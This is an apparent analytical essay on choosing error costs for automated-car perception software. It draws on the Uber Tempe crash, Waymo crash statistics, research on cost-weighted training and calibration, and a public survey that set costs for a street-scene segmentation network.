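The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the false-alarm rules mattered. By this estimate, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the wait began. If it had started braking at once, within Uber's limit on how fast the braking could build up, it would still have hit her at a little over 30 mph, instead of 39. With the looser limit Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been in the low twenties. The Tempe police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second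 squared on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres, not counting the time the brakes need to take hold.

Removing the wait alone would have changed little. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its limits, so it would have sounded the alert a second earlier and slowed gently. The limits and the rule against braking fully just to make a crash less severe mattered more than the wait, and all three came from decisions about which errors to tolerate.

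The death cannot be blamed on error costs alone. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also listed contributing factors, including Uber's poor safety culture and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired. It found that ruling out emergency braking when a crash was unavoidable had made the testing more dangerous. When Uber reran the scene with software from September 2018, the car recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away, began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. With that software, the false-alarm rules would not have been triggered.

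Uber later dropped the wait and allowed full braking to reduce the severity of a crash. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then its cars were limited to 25 mph instead of 45, so it is unclear whether the earlier restrictions had been useful at the higher speed. At the time of the crash, Uber's self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan, and Arizona had no safety-focused approval process in which an outsider might have questioned the rule.

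### Trolley cases and everyday risks

Much of the public debate about automated cars has been about the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people and a bystander can divert it to another track, where it will kill one. In the car version, the software has to choose between, for example, hitting a child and steering into a wall.

As Chan and colleagues point out, the software can't run without a decision rule, so the choice of rule comes long before any accident and applies to every image the camera takes. Critics of the trolley debate may be right that trolley cases are so rare that they hardly matter in practice, but choosing a decision rule isn't such a case. Roff, who calls the trolley problem a red herring, also holds a view close to the Wuppertal group's. She thinks the important moral choices lie in the objectives engineers give the software and in how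 they rank these when they conflict, for example when saving energy makes the ride less comfortable.

A better version of the critics' objection is that perhaps all reasonable cost matrices lead to nearly the same driving. Logic can't rule that out, and the hand-written matrices from 2019 don't settle it, since they were deliberately made very different. Testing it requires using real people's costs and counting the pedestrians the software then overlooks.

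A more serious objection is that judging known outcomes differs from judging risks. In a trolley case, everyone knows who will die. Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, note that the best-known survey of this kind, the Moral Machine experiment, assumed complete certainty about who was on the road and what would happen to them. Real cars don't have that certainty. Their own survey randomly assigned people the view of a driver, a pedestrian or an observer, gave some only 15 seconds per dilemma and let everyone answer "no preference". These more realistic conditions led to different results, which is a reason not to program a car with answers from any one questionnaire.

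Chan and colleagues deal with the objection by separating two stages of judgment. At stage 1, people judge the cost matrix, whose effects are only probabilities, and at stage 2 they judge the actual harms it leads to in concrete situations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone says missing a person is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, and a trial then shows that this setting spares three pedestrians but injures forty people in rear-end collisions. That person may approve of the matrix at stage 1 and be appalled at stage 2, or may look at the injuries and stand by the choice.

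Moral theories differ on how the stages relate. Consequentialists, who judge choices only by their results, can't finish stage 1 without looking at stage 2. Others can assess the two separately. They might accept a matrix that lowers overall risk and still refuse to offset one particular victim against another. The trolley problem belongs to stage 2, so arguments against its relevance don't automatically apply to the choice of a matrix.

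The distinction also shows how someone can fill in a matrix and get the opposite of what they wanted. Suppose a very worried person rates a missed human at 1,000,000 and a false alarm at 10,000, while a calmer person chooses 1,000 and 1. The first set of costs looks more protective, but it gives a threshold of about 1%, while the second gives about 0.1%, so the worried person's car would overlook more people. Chan and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in their public survey and suggested showing participants pictures of the consequences along with the costs.

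Pictures may not be enough. Roff mentions the Allais paradox, a well-known finding that people's choices between gambles often contradict expected utility theory. For example, many people value a reduction in risk from 1% to zero more than one from 11% to 10%. A cost-based rule treats the two reductions as equal, so no cost matrix exactly fits these people's preferences. Chan and colleagues concede that people's limited ability to reason about probabilities may be a fundamental objection to survey results.

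Their concession weakens the case for copying people's numbers into a car more than it weakens the case for consulting people. Tolmeijer and colleagues don't expect people to agree on what is right, so they suggest looking for behaviour that people consider unacceptable. For a braking rule, people might agree that a 10% threshold for "human" is too high and that a car that stops every hundred metres is useless. Engineers would then choose something in between.

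### Would better sensors settle it?

The software upgrade that would have prevented the Tempe crash is good evidence that better perception matters more than the decision rule. If a car recognises nearly everyone from 88 metres away, it will seldom face a doubtful case at close range. A sensible company with a limited budget might well spend it on perception first.

Some of the uncertainty, though, is about what people will do. A car's sensors can locate a woman on the kerb exactly, but they can't measure whether she will step into the road. At the time of the crash, Uber's software gave pedestrians outside a crosswalk no explicit goal, although it might predict a crossing from their movements if it tracked them continuously as pedestrians. The later version treated crossing there as a possible goal from the start. That makes a car more cautious near every person at the roadside, and someone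 has to decide how much it should slow down for the many who will stay where they are. Better predictions would help, but they can't remove the uncertainty, because pedestrians change their minds and may not yet have decided whether to cross.

### Cars that are already safer

The most practical objection is that automated cars have become much safer than human drivers without, as far as anyone outside the companies knows, using a public survey to decide how heavily to weigh each kind of error. Waymo's analysis covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas through June 2026. Compared with human drivers over the same distance in the same areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes. In September 2026, Waymo estimated from this that at least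 841 people had been spared an injury, assuming each crash would have injured at least one person.

The comparison is partly an estimate. Waymo has to report every crash with an alleged injury, while human drivers don't always call the police, so the company raised the human figure by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* adds an outside check from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Over about 50 million driverless miles, its researchers counted 64 crashes that a human driver would probably have had to report to the police.

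A total can hide how the benefits are shared, but Waymo also publishes figures by type of crash:

| Crashes with an injury | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Between vehicles, front to rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |

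Crashes with pedestrians have fallen by more than the average, which is evidence against the suspicion that the cars protect their passengers at the expense of people on foot. Rear-end crashes have fallen least and now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. If cautious braking causes crashes, one would expect them to be of this kind. However, the category includes both Waymo cars that hit another vehicle and Waymo cars that were hit, and a distracted driver can hit a car from behind even when it brakes reasonably.

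The airbag figures show a similar pattern. Crashes that set off an airbag in the Waymo car were 95% rarer than for human drivers. Subtracting these from all airbag crashes leaves those that set off airbags only in other vehicles, which were about 56% rarer. Part of the gap is probably harmless, since a rear-end collision tends to set off the front airbags of the car behind. Still, people inside a Waymo seem to have gained more than people in the cars around it, a difference that can't be seen from the 82% figure.

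On these figures, each of these groups is better off with the automated cars than with human drivers, so a regulator could reasonably let the cars drive without waiting for a survey. The objection succeeds in that sense, but it doesn't refute the claim that someone has weighed the errors, because Waymo's engineers must have balanced missed hazards against needless stops. Crash counts also omit needless stops and the time that passengers and other drivers lose.

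The figures also don't help anyone choose between two settings that are both safer than a human driver. Suppose human drivers would injure 100 people over some distance. With one setting, the software injures 15 pedestrians and 5 people in cars behind it, and with another, 5 pedestrians and 15 people in cars behind it. A company could truthfully advertise either as 80% safer, but people who mostly walk would have good reason to want the second, and people who mostly drive might prefer the first.

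## Whether values belong in training or in the decision step

Whoever chooses the costs, engineers have to decide where in the software to put them. The evidence so far mostly favours applying them to the network's probabilities after training, although the advantage is often small. Chan and colleagues did this in 2019, using cost matrices and leaving the network itself unchanged. The other common design puts the costs into training, so that the network learns to treat a missed pedestrian as a grave error. This seems the natural design if a car is supposed to learn people's values.

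During training, the network makes a prediction for each labelled example, and a loss function turns that prediction into a penalty. An optimiser then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct class. If the example shows a person and the network gives "person" a probability of only 10%, the penalty is 2.3. Cost-weighted training multiplies the penalty by a weight for the true class, so a weight of 99 for people raises this penalty to 228.

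A network that minimises the weighted penalty no longer outputs true probabilities. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, derive what it should output instead. If qᵧ is the probability of class y, given everything the network has learned, and wᵧ is the weight of that class, the best output is

output for y = wᵧ · qᵧ / Σₖ wₖ · qₖ

With a weight of 99 for "human" and 1 for "road", the formula gives:

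| True probability of "human" | Output after weighted training |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% |

The most-probable-class rule now outputs "human" whenever the true probability of a human is above 1%. Applying a cost ratio of 99 after ordinary training gives the same threshold, so the two designs would make the same decisions if both networks learned equally well.

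### Chest X-rays, cats and maple trees

Autor and colleagues tested this on two kinds of images. They trained a 121-layer network on 91,324 chest X-rays, each labelled with one disease or no finding. They also adapted a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of tiny photographs with 10 and 100 classes. In each experiment, one class had 99 times the weight of any other.

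They trained one version with these weights and another without them, and then applied the formula above to the second version's outputs. They judged both by the weighted loss on test images, which is exactly what the first version had trained to minimise. They also computed a utility score, which credits each correct classification with the weight of its class. The table shows averages over five runs:

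| Class with 99 times the weight | Loss, weights in training | Loss, weights afterwards | Reduction | Utility, weights in training | Utility, weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (a dense patch in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0.597 | 0.597 |
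| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.960 | 0.969 |

In every row, the network trained without the weights has the lower weighted loss. In every row except infiltration, its worst run was also better than the best run of the network trained with them. The researchers also tried weighting each X-ray class by its rarity, as the maximum likelihood rule does. Applying these weights after training again reduced the loss, from 0.723 to 0.696.

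The gains in utility are much smaller, and a car's passengers and the people around it care about its decisions, not the loss. Utility didn't change in two of the rows. The largest gain, for pneumonia, depends on few images. Pneumonia made up about 0.3% of the training data. If the proportion was similar in the test set of roughly 18,000 images, that set contained only about 55 cases. The researchers note that when a class is rare, single images heavily affect the score.

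Before its outputs were adjusted, the pneumonia network trained without weights did significantly worse than the one trained with weights. Ignoring the severity of different errors altogether was therefore the worst of the three options, so a team that can't change the decision step still has a reason to use weighted training.

None of this work involved driving. The networks put each image into a single class and never had to decide again a moment later with new information. In earlier work on X-rays with only two classes, pneumonia or not, three of the same researchers found a statistically significant but small effect. They suspect the problem grows with the number of classes. A network that labels street scenes has 19 classes, which suggests a larger effect. But the most important question in driving, whether someone is in the way, is close to a two-class problem.

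### Why weighting can weaken learning

Autor and colleagues' explanation is that a loss function determines both which output is best given what the network has learned and how much the network gains by learning more. Weighting the loss handles the first correctly but can interfere with the second.

Suppose a network can't yet distinguish two equally common kinds of object. One kind is human 10% of the time and the other 50%, so the network gives both a 30% probability of being human. With ordinary cross-entropy, learning to tell them apart would reduce the average loss by about 0.10. With weights of 1.98 for humans and 0.02 for everything else, a ratio of 99 to 1 with an average of 1, it would reduce the loss by less than 0.008. The outputs for the two kinds would be 92% and 99%, so the weighted loss is already low and training would do little to separate them. Making all the weights larger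 wouldn't help, because engineers would have to make the training steps smaller to match.

Gans (2026) turned this idea into a theorem for two classes in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*. Under certain conditions, unweighted training is at least as good as weighted training for every decision that anyone might later make with the probabilities, because weighted training pulls the probabilities towards their average. For example, unweighted training might sort doubtful objects into two equal groups that are human 0.1% and 1.5% of the time. With a threshold of 1%, the car brakes only for the second group. If weighted training instead produces groups at 0.7% and 0.9%, the car brakes for neither. Lowering the threshold wouldn't fix this, because both groups now mix higher-risk and lower-risk objects.

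The conditions matter, though. Gans gives a formula for how strongly the weighted loss rewards a small gain in knowledge at probability q, compared with the ordinary loss:

ρ(q) = w₀ · w₁ / ((1 − q) · w₀ + q · w₁)

Here w₁ is the weight of "human" and w₀ that of "road". With weights of 1.98 and 0.02, ρ is about 0.07 at a probability of 30%, exactly 1 at 1% and about 1.8 at 0.1%. The weighted loss therefore gives less reward for learning above the threshold and more below it. The theorem requires ρ never to exceed 1, which holds only if neither weight is greater than 1. Scaling the weights down would satisfy this, but it would also weaken the whole loss. So the theorem doesn't cover weights that average 1, as they did in the CIFAR experiments, and the case against weighted training depends more on the measurements than on the proof.

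A defender of weighted training could add that the weights focus learning on the distinctions that affect decisions. With a threshold of 1%, a car that can only brake or not brake will brake at both 10% and 50%, so telling them apart doesn't change what it does. This is a fair point about a finished network, but during training the network has to learn what people look like before it can separate 0.5% from 2%, and it may learn this mostly from cases with middling probabilities. Autor and colleagues concede that weighted training might be better where this early learning is very easy. The middle range is also more useful to a car that can slow down by degrees.

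Weighted training also distorts the probabilities. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* reports that rebalancing medical data in favour of the rarer outcome made models strongly overestimate risk without improving how well they ranked patients. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) reviews simulations with other kinds of models that had similar results. Engineers can in principle reverse this distortion by dividing each output by its weight and rescaling, which turns the 92% back into 10%, but they can't recover distinctions that the network never learned.

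### Where training with costs can win

*Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025) reaches a less one-sided result. It compares two methods. The first fits a probability model and then chooses the decision with the lowest expected loss, while the second tunes the model directly to produce low-loss decisions. Fitting first tends to be better at avoiding very large losses if the model can nearly represent reality, but direct tuning does better if the model is clearly the wrong kind.

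One example is a shop that must order newspapers before it knows the demand. Suppose demand is always either 20 or 80 newspapers, but the shop's model can only represent a distribution with a single peak. The best-fitting distribution centres on 50, a level of demand that never occurs. Training the same model to maximise profit gives an inaccurate estimate of demand but a better order. A large image network is far more flexible than this model, so its errors probably come more from a shortage of training examples than from an inability to represent what is on the street. That favours fitting the probabilities first and applying values in the decision step, though this might not hold for a small network running on a cheap onboard computer.

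*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) tested several kinds of cost-sensitive training on other data. None consistently beat ordinary training on real datasets, and clear gains appeared only on artificial data. Moving the threshold after training also had little effect, so these results favour neither design. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), a mathematical study of retraining a network's last layer, finds that weighting helps when the classes overlap substantially and hurts when they are far apart.

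Class weights can also lose their effect during training. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (2025) explains that once a network separates all its training examples perfectly, the weights no longer influence the boundary it draws between classes. A team could train with a weight of 99 for pedestrians, still select the most probable class at the decision step, and believe it had protected pedestrians, while the finished network behaved much like an unweighted one.

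Gans describes another reason to put costs into training, which is that people often use probabilities badly. He cites radiologists who knew that an AI system's scores were well calibrated but still overrode many of them with less accurate judgments. For such users, a simpler output with the costs already built in may lead to better decisions. A driverless car has no such user, and calculating an expected cost takes its software almost no computing power.

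Keeping the costs separate is also practical for cars, because methods that act after training don't require retraining when the costs change (*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, 2025). If a regulator decided that the cars brake too late for cyclists, the manufacturer could change a few numbers in a table that outsiders can read. If the costs were built into training, the manufacturer would have to train and test the network again, and nobody could look up the costs the network had learned. In image classification, *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) found that applying a cost matrix after training made mistakes much less serious and kept the probabilities well calibrated, while the cost-aware training methods it examined produced poorly calibrated networks.

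### What calibration guarantees to whoever sets the costs

Keeping the costs out of training makes accurate probabilities more important. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two guarantees that a perfectly calibrated two-class predictor gives its users, whatever their costs. First, their average cost matches the average they expected. Second, they could not have lowered it by responding differently to the stated probabilities. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) restates an older theorem that only a perfectly calibrated predictor gives every user the second guarantee.

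How much poor calibration harms someone depends on their cost ratio. Suppose the software gives a group of objects a 0.5% probability of being human, but 2% of them are. Someone with a cost ratio of 9 has a threshold of 10% and would drive on at either probability. Someone with a ratio of 99 has a threshold of 1%, so they would brake at 2% but drive on at 0.5%. For this person, the expected cost per object of driving on is 1.98 times the cost of a false alarm, compared with 0.98 times for braking.

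Hu and Wu built a measure on this idea in *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024). Their calibration decision loss is the most any user could gain, on average, by reacting differently to the stated probabilities, with everyone's payoffs scaled between 0 and 1. It is never more than twice the expected calibration error, so a small calibration error limits the harm to every user.

No finite test set is enough to estimate this measure. Gopalan and colleagues show that it becomes testable if one considers only corrections that keep the order of the probabilities. They also prove that, with enough data, a 1955 method called pool adjacent violators finds one such correction that no other can noticeably improve on, whatever costs someone chooses. Suppose three equally large groups of objects have stated probabilities of 10%, 20% and 30%, and the observed shares of humans are 5%, 25% and 15%.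 The last two shares are in the wrong order, so the method merges those groups and gives both the average, 20%.

Even a perfectly calibrated network's probabilities are only correct on average. Suppose such a network gives every object either a 2% or a 60% probability of being human, but half the objects in the 2% group have a 0.1% chance of being human and the other half have a 3.9% chance. This makes no difference to a person whose threshold for braking is 50%, but a person with a threshold of 1% has to brake for the whole group, although half of it is almost never human. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) proves more generally that calibrated predictions can be more useful to one decision maker than to another. Leaving values out of training therefore doesn't make a network neutral between people with different values, because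 what it learns to distinguish affects how useful it is to each of them. People who worry most about pedestrians need it to be precise at very low probabilities.

### One predictor for costs nobody has chosen yet

A network can be calibrated even if its predictions aren't very informative. Since about 2021, theorists have worked on a stronger property called omniprediction. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) describes an omnipredictor as a single model that a decision maker can train first and combine with a loss function later, without retraining. The decision maker then applies the cost-based rule to the model's output as if it were the true probability.

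An omnipredictor's guarantee is relative to a benchmark, such as the set of all small decision trees. The best tree in that set depends on the costs, so finding it would normally mean searching again whenever they change. An omnipredictor does almost as well as the best tree for each set of costs, even though its training did not use those costs. *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) points out that adapting an omnipredictor to new costs requires neither further learning nor access to the data.

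The first proof covered a broad family of convex loss functions and relied on multicalibration, which means calibration overall and within many overlapping groups. For a car, these groups might be objects at night, objects near parked vehicles and small objects. Later research has looked for more efficient methods and wider families of losses. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) treats the losses as the utility functions of different users, much like the situation of a manufacturer whose cars affect people with different values. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) also allows losses that can become infinite, as cross-entropy does when a predictor gives zero probability to something that happens.

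An omnipredictor's guarantee means little if its benchmark is weak, and matching the best small decision tree would be a poor result for a modern image network. Much of the theory also concerns yes-or-no outcomes, while a planner must handle many objects and classes. *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (2025) uses a condition for complex outcomes called decision calibration, which is easier to achieve than full calibration. Among all the cases in which a given user would take the same action, such as braking hard, the predicted loss from each possible action must be right on average. However, the developer has to know in advance which family of loss functions the users might have.

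### Why extreme cost ratios are fragile

If a missed pedestrian counts as 10,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is about 0.0001, or 0.01%. The general guarantees are of little use at this threshold. If a miss has a loss of 1, a false alarm has a loss of 0.0001. A two-class predictor with an expected calibration error of 0.01, which is good for a real network, could have a calibration decision loss as high as 0.02. That equals the loss from 200 false alarms per object, while a car that braked for everything would cause at most one. This is a worst-case bound, and the real excess is probably much smaller, but the usual calibration figures aren't enough to establish that.

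A small calibration error can also have the same effect as a large change in values. Suppose the network is slightly overconfident, and dividing its raw scores by 1.2 would correct it. An object to which it assigns a 10% probability of being human is then human about 14% of the time, so someone who asked for a cost ratio of 9 gets about 6. An object assigned a probability of 0.01% is human about 0.046% of the time, so someone who asked for a ratio of 10,000 gets roughly 2,150.

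Checking a stated probability of 0.01% takes about ten times as much data as checking the 0.1% in the earlier example. Of a million separate objects with this probability, about 100 should be people, and chance would typically shift that count by about 10. Of 10,000 objects, only about one should be a person, so finding none or two would be very weak evidence that the probability is wrong. Counting pixels instead of objects makes a test look larger than it is, since one overlooked pedestrian can cover thousands of pixels. The labels would also have to be extremely accurate. If annotators wrongly marked one patch of road in a thousand as a person, the measured share of people would be about eleven times the stated one, even if the network were perfectly calibrated.

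*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in a setting where data are much easier to collect. Its reference probabilities come from running language models about 4.3 billion times, but those for the rarest events are still too noisy to treat as exact. The paper therefore repeats its comparisons using only events that occurred at least 20 or 50 times. For a car with a threshold of 0.01%, 50 occurrences would require about 500,000 reliably labeled objects with probabilities near that threshold.

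Putting the ratio into training wouldn't avoid the problem. With a weight of 10,000, one patch of road wrongly labelled as a person would count as much as 10,000 correctly labelled patches, and the network's best output for an object with a 1% chance of being a person would be 99%. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) warns that a classifier tuned to one threshold may be very unreliable at others, so the network might not remain reliable if the ratio later changed.

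Engineers can avoid relying on the formula by testing several thresholds on recorded drives and counting the missed people and needless stops at each. The strictest settings will produce too few misses to compare precisely, but needless stops will be common enough to show where the car becomes unusable. How bad people say each error is can guide the choice among the usable thresholds. But if one person answers 10,000 and another 5,000, slight overconfidence in the network's probabilities could affect the car's behaviour more than their disagreement.

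## A public survey that set the error costs

In 2019, Chan and colleagues had to invent the error costs of an altruist and an egoist. Between June of that year and November 2020, they collected costs from the public in an online survey, in which 520 people gave 5,045 answers. They then ran a segmentation network with the average costs of different groups of respondents. With any group's costs, the network overlooked fewer people than with the most-probable-class rule. However, it overlooked more people with the costs of the groups that had rated overlooking a person as most serious than with the costs of the other groups.

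### How the survey worked

Each question showed a Cityscapes street scene, photographed from a car, with one object highlighted. If the object was a pedestrian, the participant rated how serious it would be if the software mistook the pedestrian for road, other flat ground, a static object, a traffic light or sign, or a vehicle (which included bicycles). Each rating used a slider with seven positions, from 1 to 1,000,000 in factors of ten, for how many times worse the mistake was than confusing a car with a bus. Labels next to the numbers ran from "marginal" at 1 and "nearly harmless" at 10 up to "fatal" at 1,000,000.

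Chan and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to answer throughout as either a passenger in the automated car or someone outside it. They also asked for optional personal details, such as age, gender and usual means of transport.

The five ratings in one answer all concern the same true object. But the threshold between human and road depends on two ratings from different scenes, one with a highlighted person and one with a highlighted piece of road. Participants therefore compared a missed person and a false alarm only with a car mistaken for a bus, never directly with each other.

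### What people answered

The team averaged the slider positions, so answers of 100 and 10,000 average to 1,000. These are some of the results, rounded:

| Mistake | Passenger view | Outside view | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human taken for road | 55,000 | 320,000 | 450,000 | 40,000 |
| Road taken for human | 5,200 | 11,000 | 14,000 | 5,400 |
| Vehicle taken for road | 9,300 | 51,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 |
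| Human taken for vehicle | 1,500 | 1,400 | 1,700 | 1,500 |
| Vehicle taken for human | 1,500 | 3,200 | 2,800 | 1,700 |
| Human taken for light or sign | 3,200 | 5,000 | 6,900 | 2,500 |

The first two columns and the last two divide the same participants in different ways. All four groups rated mistaking a human for road as the most serious of the 30 possible errors. People with the outside view rated it about six times as high as people with the passenger view did, and women rated it about eleven times as high as men did.

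Chan and colleagues tested whether such differences could be due to chance. They compared how much the answers varied between two groups with how much they varied within them, then shuffled the answers between the groups a million times and repeated the calculation each time. The shuffled groups differed more than the real ones in only 0.52% of the shuffles for the two viewpoints, and in none for women and men.

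The result for the viewpoints may be weaker than it looks. If the test shuffled single answers, as the description suggests, it treated the roughly ten answers from each participant as if they came from ten different people. Someone who calls one mistake fatal probably rates other mistakes as severe too, so large differences would arise by chance more often than the test assumes. The gender result passes the test by a wider margin, but gender can't be assigned at random, so the difference might come from something else that varied between the women and men who took part.

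The participants as a whole differed much more from the equal-cost rule than the groups did from each other. The team added up the differences over the whole matrix and got 14.4 between the participants and equal costs, 4.0 between the viewpoints, and 3.6 between women and men. The larger difference is hardly surprising, since the equal-cost rule would match only people who set every slider to the same position. Similar group averages don't show that individuals agree, because people within a group can disagree widely.

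### What the costs did to the network

The network was again DeepLabv3+, in a version that Nvidia had trained. Chan and colleagues ran it on the 500 validation images of Cityscapes and counted the people it missed within 46.5 metres and within 20.6 metres of the car, the braking distances they assumed for 50 km/h and 30 km/h. A person again counted as detected only if the network found more than half of their pixels.

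| Costs | Overlooked within 46.5 m | Overlooked within 20.6 m | Recall, human pixels | Precision, human pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 745 | 90 | 91.8% | 88.2% |
| Passenger view | 534 | 77 | 94.6% | 85.0% |
| Men | 550 | 79 | 94.2% | 85.6% |
| Women | 599 | 81 | 94.0% | 86.0% |
| Outside view | 607 | 82 | 93.7% | 86.2% |

With the passenger group's costs, the network overlooked 211 fewer people within the longer distance than with equal costs, a reduction of 28%. People more than 20.6 metres away accounted for 198 of the 211. At 50 km/h, a warning is most useful at that range, but a real car would also get several more images before it had to act, whereas the study used only single images.

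The improvement lowered precision by 3.2 percentage points, which Chan and colleagues think could still be considered acceptable. Their comments from industry describe the false-positive rate as almost unchanged, but that is generous, since their pixel counts imply that false "human" pixels rose by more than a third, from about 1.76 million to 2.38 million. Still, the public's average error costs were quite moderate compared with the invented altruistic matrix of 2019. They added only about 1.6 false pixels for each real one recovered, while that matrix added about 27 in the street area.

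The published version gives two wrong percentages for the longer distance. It says that the network overlooked 18.9% of 2,394 people with equal costs and 13.5% with the passenger group's costs. But the numbers of people overlooked, 745 and 534, are 31.1% and 22.3% of that total. The printed percentages would fit a total of about 3,950, so perhaps the team divided by everyone in the images instead of everyone within 46.5 metres. Chan and colleagues' preprint of June 2022 has the same percentages. The figures for the shorter distance are consistent with the stated total of 817. The mismatch doesn't affect the comparison between the groups, because they all have the same denominator, but it makes the network look much better than it was, since with equal costs it overlooked nearly a third of the people within braking distance rather than about a fifth.

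The other error concerns overall accuracy, measured by mean intersection over union. The text attributes the best score among the survey groups, 82.3%, to the outside group, but the table attributes it to the passenger group and lists 81.1% for the outside group. Equal costs scored 90.0%. The survey costs were bound to do worse on a measure that treats all classes alike. Part of the gap may also be because the survey left out the sky, so the software had to label it as something else.

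With almost any matrix that treats a missed person as clearly worse than a false alarm, the system would find more people than with the default. An engineer could have picked such a matrix without asking anybody, so the results don't show that the public chose good costs. They do answer the objection that all reasonable costs might lead to the same result. Compared with equal costs, the participants' average costs changed the number of overlooked people by 138 to 211. Differences between the groups were smaller, at most 73 people within the longer distance and 5 within the shorter one. With different participants, a difference of 5 people out of 817 could easily disappear or change direction.

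### Why higher ratings led to more overlooked people

Women and respondents with the outside view assigned a far higher cost to mistaking a human for road than the other groups did. Yet the network overlooked more people when it used their costs. Chan and colleagues attribute this to the higher costs both groups also assigned to false alarms, which partly or wholly offset their concern about missed people.

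In an example with invented numbers close to the real ones, costs of 10^5.5 for a missed human and 10^4 for a false alarm give a threshold of 3.1%. Reducing the costs to 10^4.7 and 10^3 lowers the threshold to 2.0%, so the software reports humans more readily even though a miss costs less than a sixth as much.

The actual averages are less simple. Applying the two-class formula to the published matrices gives the probability that "human" needs in order to win against each other class, if those are the only two possibilities:

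| Other class | Passenger view | Men | Women | Outside view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 8.7% | 11.9% | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Other flat ground | 27% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Static objects | 26% | 27% | 30% | 28% |
| Lights and signs | 44% | 46% | 33% | 33% |
| Vehicles | 50% | 54% | 62% | 70% |

The columns are ordered by the number of overlooked people, from fewest to most. In the road row, women and people with the outside view have the lowest thresholds, so their concern about missed people wasn't cancelled out there. If road were the only alternative to "human", the decision rule should have found the most people when using their error costs.

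The vehicle row does follow the order of the results. All the groups assigned about the same cost to mistaking a human for a vehicle, but the outside group assigned the reverse mistake about twice the cost that the passenger group did. For people partly hidden behind cars, who accounted for many of the missed pixels in 2019, the choice between "human" and "vehicle" may well matter more than the one between "human" and "road". With equal costs, every threshold in the table would be 50%, so the costs from three of the four groups made the software less likely than the default to report a human instead of a vehicle.

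Vehicles also matter where there is no vehicle at all. In the 51/49 scene, the passenger group's averages give these expected costs:

- Predicting "road": 0.49 × 55,000 ≈ 27,000
- Predicting "human": 0.51 × 5,200 ≈ 2,700
- Predicting "vehicle": 0.51 × 2,600 + 0.49 × 1,500 ≈ 2,050
- Predicting "light or sign": 0.51 × 910 + 0.49 × 3,200 ≈ 2,050

The software would therefore report a vehicle or a traffic light, although the network assigned no probability to either. With the averages of the other three groups, it would report a light or sign. This makes some sense, because participants presumably assumed that a car would avoid a traffic light just as it would avoid a person, so either label would prevent the worst outcome. But the planner wouldn't predict that an object labeled as a traffic light could step into the lane, and the team would count this person as overlooked.

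If the rest of the probability is road, "human" is chosen only when its probability is above about 64% with the passenger group's costs and above about 78% with the outside group's. The two-class thresholds for road, 8.7% and 3.2%, had suggested the opposite order. The explanation by Chan and colleagues is therefore right about the two viewpoints, but the effect comes through the other labels. The outside group rated mistaking road for a human 4,800 points worse than mistaking it for a vehicle, while the passenger group rated it only 2,700 points worse. Because of this extra concern about false humans, more doubtful objects are classed as vehicles.

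For men and women, the same calculation gives about 70% and 65%, the reverse of the actual order. Their difference must therefore have another source, most likely people in front of or behind real vehicles and static objects. Chan and colleagues don't report which labels the overlooked people received, so this explanation remains uncertain.

Probably no participant wanted these results. Someone who moves the slider for a missed pedestrian to "fatal" is asking for a careful car and doesn't expect a later answer about a highlighted van to undo part of that request.

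### How far the numbers can be trusted

At the end of the survey, 412 participants rated its difficulty on a scale from 1, "very simple", to 5, "extremely complicated". The average was 3.04, close to the middle option, "challenging", with a standard deviation of 0.88. The other 108 gave no rating. If some of them gave up before the end, the average probably understates the difficulty.

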